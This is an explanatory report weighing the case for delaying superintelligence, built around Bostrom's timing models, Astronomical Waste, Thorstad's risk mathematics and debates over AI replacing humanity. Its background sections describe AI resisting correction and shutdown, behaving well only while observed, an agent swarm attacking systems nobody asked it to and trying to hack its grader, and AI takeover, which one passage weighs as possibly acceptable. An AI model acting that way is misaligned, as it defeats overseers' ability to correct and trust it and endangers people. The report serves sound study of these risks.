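# Slowing or delaying superintelligence: the reasons, the costs, and whether waiting reduces the risk

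## What delay means and what is weighed against it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying. Researchers, executives and governments disagree about whether these companies should continue at full speed, slow down, pause, or leave superintelligence to a later generation. Those who favour delay fear that a mistake with it could end humanity. Their opponents answer that people would die during a delay from diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and they doubt that the extra years would make building it any safer.

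Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The gap between the two may be short, and some writers do not separate them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does not define either term precisely in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, because his argument does not depend on where the line falls. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including those that companies have not released. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI.

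Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and misalignment is the failure to achieve this. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, so a worldwide tyranny that could never end would count even if it killed no one. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but if people survived under its control, humanity's loss of potential might still be drastic and permanent.

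### Why misalignment could be fatal

*The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, makes the starkest version of the case. MIRI argues that progress will not stop at human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing of the board game Go to outplaying any human in three days. Long and difficult tasks require a system that keeps pursuing an objective and works around obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent upsets its plan. Developers cannot yet set that objective precisely, because they train a neural network instead of designing its parts, and training shapes only the behaviour they can observe. Natural selection similarly favoured whatever spread human genes, but it left people with a taste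 for sugar and fat that serves them badly now that junk food exists. A very capable system with the wrong objective would resist correction and shutdown, since either would interfere with the objective, and it would compete with people for resources and control. Engineers usually remove such faults by trial and error, but the first serious error with such a system could leave no chance to try again.

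MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable number, and at another time said he thinks the risk is more than 50%. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the gap between Hinton's two figures is a reason to treat all such estimates as rough expressions of worry.

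Some people who have studied the argument closely reject it. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, judges extinction caused by AI very unlikely. He observes that language models have become better at following users' wishes and safety guidelines, and finds no evidence that they are pretending when they behave well, as they do in the vast majority of conversations. MIRI replies that good conduct under observation, from a system with little power, reveals almost nothing about what a far stronger system would do. Evidence since Barnett wrote in January 2026 is also less reassuring. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites an episode in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was slight and the episode proves little about superintelligence,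 but it is hard to reconcile with the view that worries about misalignment rest only on logical possibility.

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, who could then easily create dangerous technologies. He writes that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. Even a system that did exactly what its user wanted would cause a disaster if the user wanted to create a plague. If Nielsen is right, solving alignment would not by itself end the case for delay.

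### Pause, pacing and deferral

"Delay" covers several policies. A pause stops frontier capability work for a stated time or until developers meet a stated condition. Pacing slows the growth of frontier capabilities, but Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Deferral puts superintelligence off for decades.

Actual proposals do not always fit a single category. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for MIRI, would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed safely, while letting people keep using today's safe applications. This is formally a conditional pause, but it would become a deferral if the condition took forty years to meet. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* is more modest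 than any of these. Its signatories want the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on the subject in his own name, calls this "building the brakes", which a person can support without wanting a slowdown now.

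A delay can also come before or after a system is built. Bostrom divides the wait for AI into the time until AGI is technically ready and any further time before its owners deploy it at scale. He expects safety to improve fastest in the months just after AGI becomes available, because researchers could then examine the real system instead of extrapolating from weaker models, and could use its abilities in their own work.

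This preference for a late pause depends on the tests being informative. If a capable system behaved well only while its developers were watching, as MIRI fears, a year of tests on the finished system might produce only false confidence. The boundary between building and deploying is also blurred. Amodei attributes the recent acceleration of AI mainly to AI's growing role in building its own successors, so a company may already be using an unreleased model to help build the next one. A pause that covered only public release would not stop that work.

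If a pause stops large training runs while chip factories and theorists continue as before, it creates an overhang, a stock of chips and methods that makes progress faster once the pause ends. Bostrom and Carlsmith both count this among the ways a pause could backfire, since the sudden advance afterwards might be harder to handle than steady progress. A ban wide enough to cover chips and algorithms would reduce the overhang but require much heavier policing.

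### Whose interests count, and which dangers

Much of the disagreement about delay would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts, because part of it is moral. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Models of delay that use this view apply it to people alive now. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what we do. For example, when a couple is deciding whether to have a child, the happiness the child would have is a reason to have the child on the impersonal view but not on the person-affecting view.

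On the person-affecting view, extinction from superintelligence would mean the death of some eight billion people. That loss is terrible but finite, and it is weighed against the deaths that continue during a delay, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day from disease, ageing and other causes. On the impersonal view, extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, and a few decades of delay matter little by comparison. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in one paper and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. Barnett also concentrates on people alive today, but he does so because he thinks nobody can predict effects over millions or billions of years well enough to guide decisions.

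The other distinction is between transition risk and background risk. Transition risk is the one-off chance that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, for as long as the world waits. Some authors call the first a step risk and the second a form of state risk. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a dangerous operation or live with a smaller daily risk. If surgeons are getting better, the patient has a reason to wait, but not too long, because the daily risk adds up. Safety progress, the rate at which research and testing lower the transition risk, corresponds to the surgeons' improvement.

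Bostrom replaces an older comparison, Russian roulette, with that of a surgical patient. A roulette player who declines to pull the trigger goes home safe, and he argues that humanity has no such safe option. But the surgery comparison also has a weakness. A patient consents to an operation on only their own body, after a diagnosis and with statistics from earlier patients, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, with no earlier cases to consult.

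The moral view determines which risk of waiting is weighed against the risk of launching. On the person-affecting view, the risk of waiting is each person's ordinary chance of dying. Bostrom assumes that people today have 40 years left on average, which means a yearly chance of death of about 2.5%. If the concern is the survival of the species, the relevant risk is the background risk to humanity as a whole, which is presumably much smaller. Purely for illustration, this example assumes that the background risk is 0.1% a year, that a launch today would carry a 10% transition risk, and that one more year of research would lower the transition risk to 9%.

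| | Launch today | Launch in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an average person alive now reaches a successful launch | 90% | just under 89% |
| Chance that humanity reaches a successful launch | 90% | just under 91% |

Given the same facts about AI, the average person should want to go ahead, while someone concerned for the species should want to wait. If safety progress were faster, both should want to wait, and if the background risk were high enough, both should want to go ahead. Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could raise the background risk, for instance by making new biological weapons easier to produce.

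### The range of positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want the longest delay. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a global treaty of unlimited duration banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom reads them as still hoping for superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait, with a team of people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence to guide the world through the transition.

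The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recommends that the governments of the United States and China hold superintelligence back until 2040, but does not predict that they will. In the scenario of its *AI 2040*, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo is one of its six authors (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The plan is closer to a long slowdown than to a halt. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe roughly a decade of slower development in the open.

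Amodei asks for a shorter delay. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment.

Considering the interests of people alive today, Bostrom favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he adds that his models alone are not enough to decide policy.

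Barnett rejects any presumption in favour of delay and wants AI to go faster, but he would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The first delay reduces the risk a hundred times as much per year of waiting as the second, and he does not say where between them his limit lies.

Almost nobody on this list wants to prevent superintelligence forever, and even the strongest accelerationist on it would wait if waiting reduced the risk enough. They disagree about how large the transition risk is, how fast it would fall with time, and how waiting would affect people in the meantime.

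### What the evidence has to answer

Barnett says that a decade without the medical advances AI could bring would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and age-related decline. That looks high, because about 170,000 people die each day from all causes, or about 620 million over ten years. The harm from delay also depends on how many of those deaths superintelligence would have prevented, and how soon, and on any economic growth the world gave up.

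Writers disagree about whether delay lowers the risk. Carlsmith starts from the premise that safety work takes time, and that a developer without enough time to make the next system safe will fail however good its researchers are. Barnett replies that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because millions of people used them and engineers fixed what went wrong, and that a halt interrupts this process. Amodei thinks the case for delay has strengthened as the technology has advanced. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had, whereas current models give them a great deal to study.

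A developer with a lead over its rivals can use that lead to work on safety without anyone's permission, but only until the rivals catch up. A longer delay needs rules that bind several companies or countries. Governments can control compute, because frontier AI needs large amounts of it from a very specific supply chain. Carlsmith is nonetheless fairly pessimistic about regulation within a single country, and more so about restraint between countries, where no body can make and enforce rules as a government can. Bostrom warns that a failed attempt at delay could also do harm by driving the work into secret or military programmes.

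## The argument from future generations

The impersonal view gives the strongest moral reason for delay, because on that view extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of the people it kills. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) set out the best-known version of the argument, more than twenty years before Bostrom's work on the timing of superintelligence. It is addressed to utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, no matter whose it is. The paper is about technology in general and space settlement, with AI only in the background. It is relevant to superintelligence because a successful launch might bring space settlement much closer, and a failed one might prevent it forever.

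### What each second of delay costs

Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. Bostrom asks how many people an advanced civilisation could support with that energy, and counts the lives it could have supported before settlement begins as lost.

His estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by thirteen zeros). According to an estimate he cites, a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated human minds at once, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

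Bostrom converts this into about 10²⁹ lives per second. A century has 3.2 billion seconds, so the result should be 3 × 10²⁸, roughly a third of his figure. The difference is acceptable as rounding to a power of ten, but he later writes "more than" 10²⁹, which is too high. He offers a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, or 10²³ people at a time. The loss on that estimate is about 30 trillion lives per second, so his "over ten trillion" is correct.

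Even on the lower estimate, one year of delay means 10²¹ fewer lives, about ten billion times the number of people who have ever lived. A utilitarian who considered only this loss would want technology to advance as fast as possible. Hardly any charity could do as much good as a project that brought settlement forward by one second.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom rejects that conclusion because it leaves out the chance that humanity never settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. Such a delay therefore loses only a tiny fraction of the future that an existential catastrophe would destroy. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

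He does not show the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. A billion years is ten million centuries, and with 10²³ people alive in each century, a settled future contains 10³⁰ lives. One per cent of that is 10²⁸ lives. A year of delay loses 10²¹ lives, so one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay.

A more careful calculation includes the risk that remains after the delay. If humanity has a 90% chance of a billion-year future, raising the chance to 91% is worth a delay of up to 11 million years. Starting from 50%, the same one-point improvement is worth almost 20 million years, because losing years to a delay matters less when humanity is less likely to have them anyway. Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million" years is therefore right for a billion-year future but too low for a longer one.

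The number of people cancels out of this comparison. Replacing 10²³ with 10³⁸ makes extinction and delay worse by the same factor, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of ten million years. Readers who find the talk of superclusters and simulated minds fanciful can ignore it, because the result depends only on how long the future would last compared with the delay.

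On these assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by about one in a billion. Barnett would refuse to wait ten years to raise that chance by one percentage point, but by Bostrom's calculation the benefit of waiting would be about a million times the loss. Bostrom recognised in 2003, however, that someone who counts only people alive now has to weigh speed against safety.

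### What the sum assumes

The argument adds up well-being across possible people. Each extra happy person counts in full however many others exist, and a happy person who never comes into existence counts as a loss. Bostrom's argument also works with a weaker assumption. Someone who values diversity might think that the trillionth similar life adds little, but the argument would still apply if a significant part of what they value kept growing with the population. It has no force for people who think there is nothing wrong with not creating a happy life.

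The argument also assumes that those future lives would be good. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because most people think that even present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle space could presumably make lives at least as good.

The argument also requires that a benefit not count for less merely because it comes later. Bostrom says the argument still holds with some discounting, but even a low discount rate greatly shortens the delay that a gain in safety can justify. Without discounting, raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% is worth a delay of 11 million years. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, it is worth about 13 months, and at 0.1% about 11 years. Economists routinely discount the harm from climate change by several per cent a year, though only part of that rate reflects a preference for the present in itself. Many philosophers find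 that preference hard to defend, since a person's pain does not seem to matter less because it comes later.

Finally, the sum assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will last for a very long time. A constant risk of extinction reduces the value of the future just as a discount rate does, because later years count only if someone is alive to enjoy them. Unlike a discount rate, the risk is a matter of fact, so a utilitarian cannot dismiss it as a moral mistake.

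### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad bases his objection on this point in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts, for the sake of argument, utilitarian ethics and the high estimates of risk common among people who worry about extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and Thorstad assumes a 20% risk per century.

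Suppose that the risk stays at 20% in every later century, and that every century humanity survives has the same value. The chance of surviving one century is 0.8, of surviving two 0.64, of surviving three 0.512, and so on. These add up to an expected future of only four centuries. If this century's risk were removed completely and later risks stayed the same, the series would become 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, which adds up to five, a gain of one century. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% would gain five years.

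If the risk per century is *r*, the expected future lasts (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, and lowering this century's risk by *c* adds *c*/*r* centuries.

| Risk in every century | Expected future | Gain from removing all of this century's risk | Gain from removing one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 1 century | 5 years |
| 10% | 9 centuries | 1 century | 10 years |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 1 century | 1 century |

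Higher risk makes each percentage point of reduction less valuable, contrary to what most people expect. Thorstad compares two patients who each have a 20% chance of dying per day. The first is at risk only for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense to spend heavily on getting them through the weekend. The second is at risk for a year and will almost certainly die whatever anyone does.

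A natural reply is that later centuries would be far better than this one, with more people living better lives. Thorstad tests this by letting the value of a century grow over time, and considers cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation expanding through space in every direction, the cut is worth about 60 times as much. These gains are larger but hardly astronomical. They also do little for the case for delay, because if a delay postpones the growth, the value it loses rises in the same proportion. If the 20% risk also applied during the delay, cutting risk by one percentage point would still justify waiting only five or six years.

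A "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by lasting safety, would rescue Bostrom's conclusion. If the danger lasted two centuries and then fell to 0.1% a century, the same cut of a tenth would be worth 16 centuries by Thorstad's formula. (His text gives 160, but his table agrees with the formula.) If the danger lasted fifty centuries, the cut would be worth only about a tenth of a century, even if the risk afterwards fell to 0.01% a century.

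Humanity can expect Bostrom's billion-year future only if the risk falls far below 0.1%, to around one in ten million per century. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that at a risk of 0.001% every thousand years, the chance of surviving a billion years is only about 0.0045%. Yet the expected future at that level of risk is still 100 million years, and one per cent of that is a million years. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds even at a risk that would almost certainly end humanity within a billion years, though it does not hold at 20% per century.

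Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but a much smaller value could justify delay. Barnett rejects a ten-year delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point, yet that trade breaks even if the risk is 10% in every century. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, a one-point reduction now would be worth about a thousand years, far more than the ten years lost. Even a delay of several decades would then be worthwhile, provided it really lowered the risk by a point.

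People who expect the risk to fall often say that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that they rarely explain how. Better institutions might make governments more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. Another argument, based on Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, is that richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, as with climate change, whereas the feared risks from AI and engineered diseases come from technology itself. Thorstad also doubts that settling other planets would help soon enough. Settlements on Mars would protect humanity from an asteroid, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

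Thorstad leaves aside, as too complicated for his paper, the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by giving a single authority the power to manage every other risk. This argument matters most for this report. Bostrom now suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If so, the transition to superintelligence might be the last great danger, and a small improvement in the odds of surviving it would be worth a great deal. It would be worth less if superintelligence arrived safely but rival states then used it to develop ever more dangerous weapons. A single authority would prevent that, but it might be a permanent tyranny, which also counts as an existential catastrophe.

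### If AI takes humanity's place

An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing behind, but AI systems that did so would presumably survive, and might go on to build a civilisation and settle space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He agrees that it would be terrible for the eight billion people who died. But the enormous number of later lives in Bostrom's sum might still exist, as the lives of AIs, and a consistent utilitarian does not care which species enjoys the well-being.

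If that is right, the usual case for delay needs an extra premise, either that the AIs' lives would be worth less or that the human species matters for its own sake. Many people hold the second view, but it does not follow from utilitarianism. In an earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett compared three moral perspectives and found that a long delay to work on alignment looked clearly beneficial from only one, which was not total utilitarianism.

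Bostrom's estimates lend the objection some support. His higher estimate consists entirely of simulated minds, so anyone who uses it accepts that a mind running on a computer can have a life worth living. It would be inconsistent to include those minds in the loss from extinction but dismiss AIs because they are made of silicon. A simulation of a human brain is still more likely to be conscious than an arbitrary AI, because it copies a system known to be conscious.

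Barnett goes too far in saying that Bostrom's argument was specifically about the loss of all intelligent life. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk also covers a permanent, drastic loss of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. Under that definition, the death of every human would not be an existential catastrophe if a thriving AI civilisation replaced them, but it would be if the machines felt nothing, an outcome Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks the worry about unfeeling machines rests on a confusion about consciousness, but nobody knows which systems are conscious, and an AI could also be conscious and miserable.

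Several readers discussed this under Barnett's post. Dylan Richardson thought it quite plausible that AIs would be sentient, but objected that their minds might be far stranger than Barnett supposed, perhaps with experiences that began and ended with each task. Such minds might never build a civilisation. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people could use AI to make a biological weapon before machines could maintain themselves. If everyone died, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop running. This would be as final as an asteroid strike, and it is close to the misuse that worries Nielsen.

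The longest exchange was with a reader named Denkenberger. He argued that a future run by AIs is very unlikely to have exactly the same value as one run by humans, and that with so much at stake, even a tiny proportional difference would be enormous. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now would probably only postpone it. Humans might keep control for a few more centuries and then lose it, so the effect on the distant future would disappear. Denkenberger agreed that humanity would probably lose control eventually, but noted that Barnett's answer requires this to be certain, and that even a small chance of lasting control leaves the stakes astronomical.

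The arithmetic supports Denkenberger's argument. Suppose that a human-run future would be 10% better than an AI-run one, and that preventing a takeover has only a 1% chance of making human control permanent. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still gain 1/100,000 of the value of the whole future. If that future lasts a billion years, the gain is equivalent to 10,000 years, which is far longer than any delay under discussion.

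This calculation assumes that the human future would be better. If the AI future were 10% better, the same calculation would support letting the AIs take over. Denkenberger says that the vast majority of people expect a worse future under AI, but Barnett could fairly ask what evidence they have about the values or experiences of machines that do not yet exist. Without such evidence, the best reply is that people can end a delay whenever they choose, while a takeover might be permanent. Waiting would give researchers time to find out whether AIs have experiences and whether those experiences are good. This is a reasonable utilitarian argument for delay, but only if the research makes progress in that time.

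### Lower risk is not the same as longer delay

In his recent paper, Bostrom describes his 2003 result cautiously, writing that very long delays can "theoretically" be best on the impersonal view if they lower existential risk. Moral argument cannot show that they would, and he did not argue in 2003 that going slower would make any particular technology safer.

This gap is serious because the sum is so sensitive to small effects. If a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk is enough to justify a year's delay, an equally small increase is enough to rule it out. A pause might raise the risk slightly, for instance by creating an overhang. No forecast of AI risk is accurate to nearly one part in a billion, so the large numbers cannot settle whether to wait, though they make it more important to find out how waiting affects the risk.

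The argument also does not favour delay over other ways of reducing the same risk. Barnett asks whether some alternative could achieve as much without the harm to people alive today, and a utilitarian should ask this too. Barnett believes that delay would not meaningfully lower the risk from AI. Someone who agreed with him could accept every premise of *Astronomical Waste* and still have no reason to wait, while each year of waiting would mean 10²¹ fewer lives.

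## How long people alive today should want to wait

Someone who counts only people alive now can leave out the 10²¹ lives that a year of waiting might prevent, and the far larger number that extinction would prevent. That leaves about eight billion people, all of whom will eventually die if medicine stays as it is. A superintelligence might cure ageing, but it might also kill them sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates that these people should want to wait less than twenty years under most of the assumptions he tries.

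Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette made by writers such as Hunt and Yampolskiy in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). He uses the comparison of a heart patient instead. Besides the chance that surgeons will improve, the patient must consider how much risk to tolerate, how much to value years in the distant future and how much better life would be with a healthy heart. Bostrom gives each of these a number in his models.

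### Now or never

The simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left to live. He subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds the result. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

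If a launch would kill everyone with probability *x*, launching gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better as long as *x* is below 97%.

The highest tolerable risk depends heavily on how much people would gain from a successful launch. If it added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 67%.

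These figures refer to the chance that everyone dies. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher, perhaps 100%, since misalignment might not kill everyone. But the model treats death as the worst possible outcome. When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Any real chance of an outcome worse than death would lower the tolerable risk.

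### When waiting stops paying

People could also wait and launch later. In Bostrom's timing model, each person has a yearly chance of death of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A person's expected remaining years are then:

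E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time a person can expect to live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this comes out negative, people should launch at once. The formula is easier to understand as a rule about risk, because *t*\* is simply the moment when the risk has fallen to:

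*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Waiting stops being worthwhile once another year adds as much risk of death as it removes. Suppose the risk of dying in the launch is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by five percentage points. It also exposes each person to a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but half of those who die would have died in the launch anyway, so the net added risk is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years, the launch risk is down to about 19%. Another year would lower it by only about two points, and the net risk added by waiting has risen to about the same amount.

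| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If progress cuts the risk by 50% a year, little risk is left after four years. At 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers a 50% risk by only half a percentage point, less than the 1.25 points lost by waiting, so it is better not to wait at all. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8% a year. Much longer waits make sense only if the starting risk is very high. With a 99% risk and progress of 1% a year, for example, the best wait is 35.5 years.

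A commenter who programmed the model found a mistake in Bostrom's table of results. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table lists 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. Contrary to another of the commenter's worries, people who repeated the calculation every year would not postpone the launch forever, because *p*\* stays the same while the actual risk keeps falling towards it.

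Missing the best date by a few years reduces life expectancy only slightly. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and launching on the best date gives about 910. Waiting 20 years, more than twice the best wait, still gives about 813. In this example, any wait shorter than about 28 years is better than launching immediately.

All these waits are too short because the model assumes that people alive today have the same 2.5% chance of dying every year. That rate fits the roughly 40 years they have left on average, but relatively few of them will die in the next ten. Among eight billion people, it would mean 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. With 0.8% in place of 2.5%, the best wait in the same example is almost 20 years, and the launch risk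 is about 6%. That wait is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The best wait for this example is therefore between 9 and 20 years.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom next applies a discount rate of 3% a year to future years of life. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the present life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch therefore offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much, so they have more reason to be careful.

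A better life after the launch shortens the best wait, because people lose more by postponing it. But they must survive the launch to enjoy that life, so even one 10,000 times better would not justify an immediate launch at every level of risk. A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after the launch is no better than now. If life is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

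Bostrom then allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Drawing on estimates from health economics, he assumes that the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74, so that later years add less than earlier ones. This is fairly mild risk aversion. Under this assumption, people would take the coin toss if winning multiplied their remaining life by 2.6, but many would surely still refuse.

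The table shows the best wait from a starting risk of 50% as he adds each consideration to the ones before it.

| What counts | Progress of 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Also discounting at 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Also life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Also risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

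People with quite different attitudes to risk and time should agree to within a year on how long to wait if safety progress is fast, but their answers should depend almost entirely on those attitudes if it is slow.

### A pause with the finished system

The models so far assume that AGI is ready now and that safety work proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a model with several phases. He expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", once researchers can study the real system, followed by diminishing returns as they solve the easier problems.

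In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI is ready, and 25% a year for the year after that. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that. Safety work cuts the risk almost in half in the first 1.3 years. At the 5% rate, it removes less than a quarter of the remaining risk over the next five years.

Because most of the gains from a pause come at its beginning, the best pause is usually short. Suppose AGI is five years away, safety progress until then is 5% a year, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. The best pause after AGI arrives is then 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 20% at launch. If the risk today were 20%, the best pause would be about nine months. Pauses of more than two years make sense only if the risk today is around 80% or higher.

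The windfall also gives people a reason to want AGI sooner. If they could choose its date too, in the 50% example they should want it immediately, followed by the same 1.3-year pause. They would launch five years earlier, at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks leaders may have more control over the pause than over the date of AGI, which depends on technical difficulty and on competition between developers.

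He gives reasons to expect a windfall, but no measurements support the figure of 70%. If studying the finished system taught researchers no more than studying its predecessors, the case for rushing to AGI and pausing only at the end would largely disappear.

If dangerous uses of near-AGI systems doubled the yearly death rate around the time AGI arrives, the nine-month pause would shrink to less than four months.

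### Tests before launch

The models so far assume that people know how risky a launch would be, but Bostrom also considers a version in which they do not. When AGI becomes available, the true risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. Such tests can identify a very risky system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

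People then do better to let test results decide when to launch than to fix a date in advance. They launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario where AGI is available now, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true risk starts at 1% and 8.9 years if it starts at 99%.

Testing can change both the wait and the risk at launch in either direction. In that scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People still benefit there, because they no longer spend years waiting for systems that were probably safe. The gains are modest, at most 3.6% of expected value, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive. He also leaves out MIRI's worry that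 a dangerous system might behave well only when observed.

### Old, sick and poor people

Averages obscure large conflicts of interest between people with different life expectancies. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, the timing formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost thirteen years for someone with sixty. The real gap is wider, because the model gives anyone with sixty years left a 1.7% yearly chance of death. A healthy 20-year-old's chance is about 0.07%, so they lose almost nothing by waiting at first.

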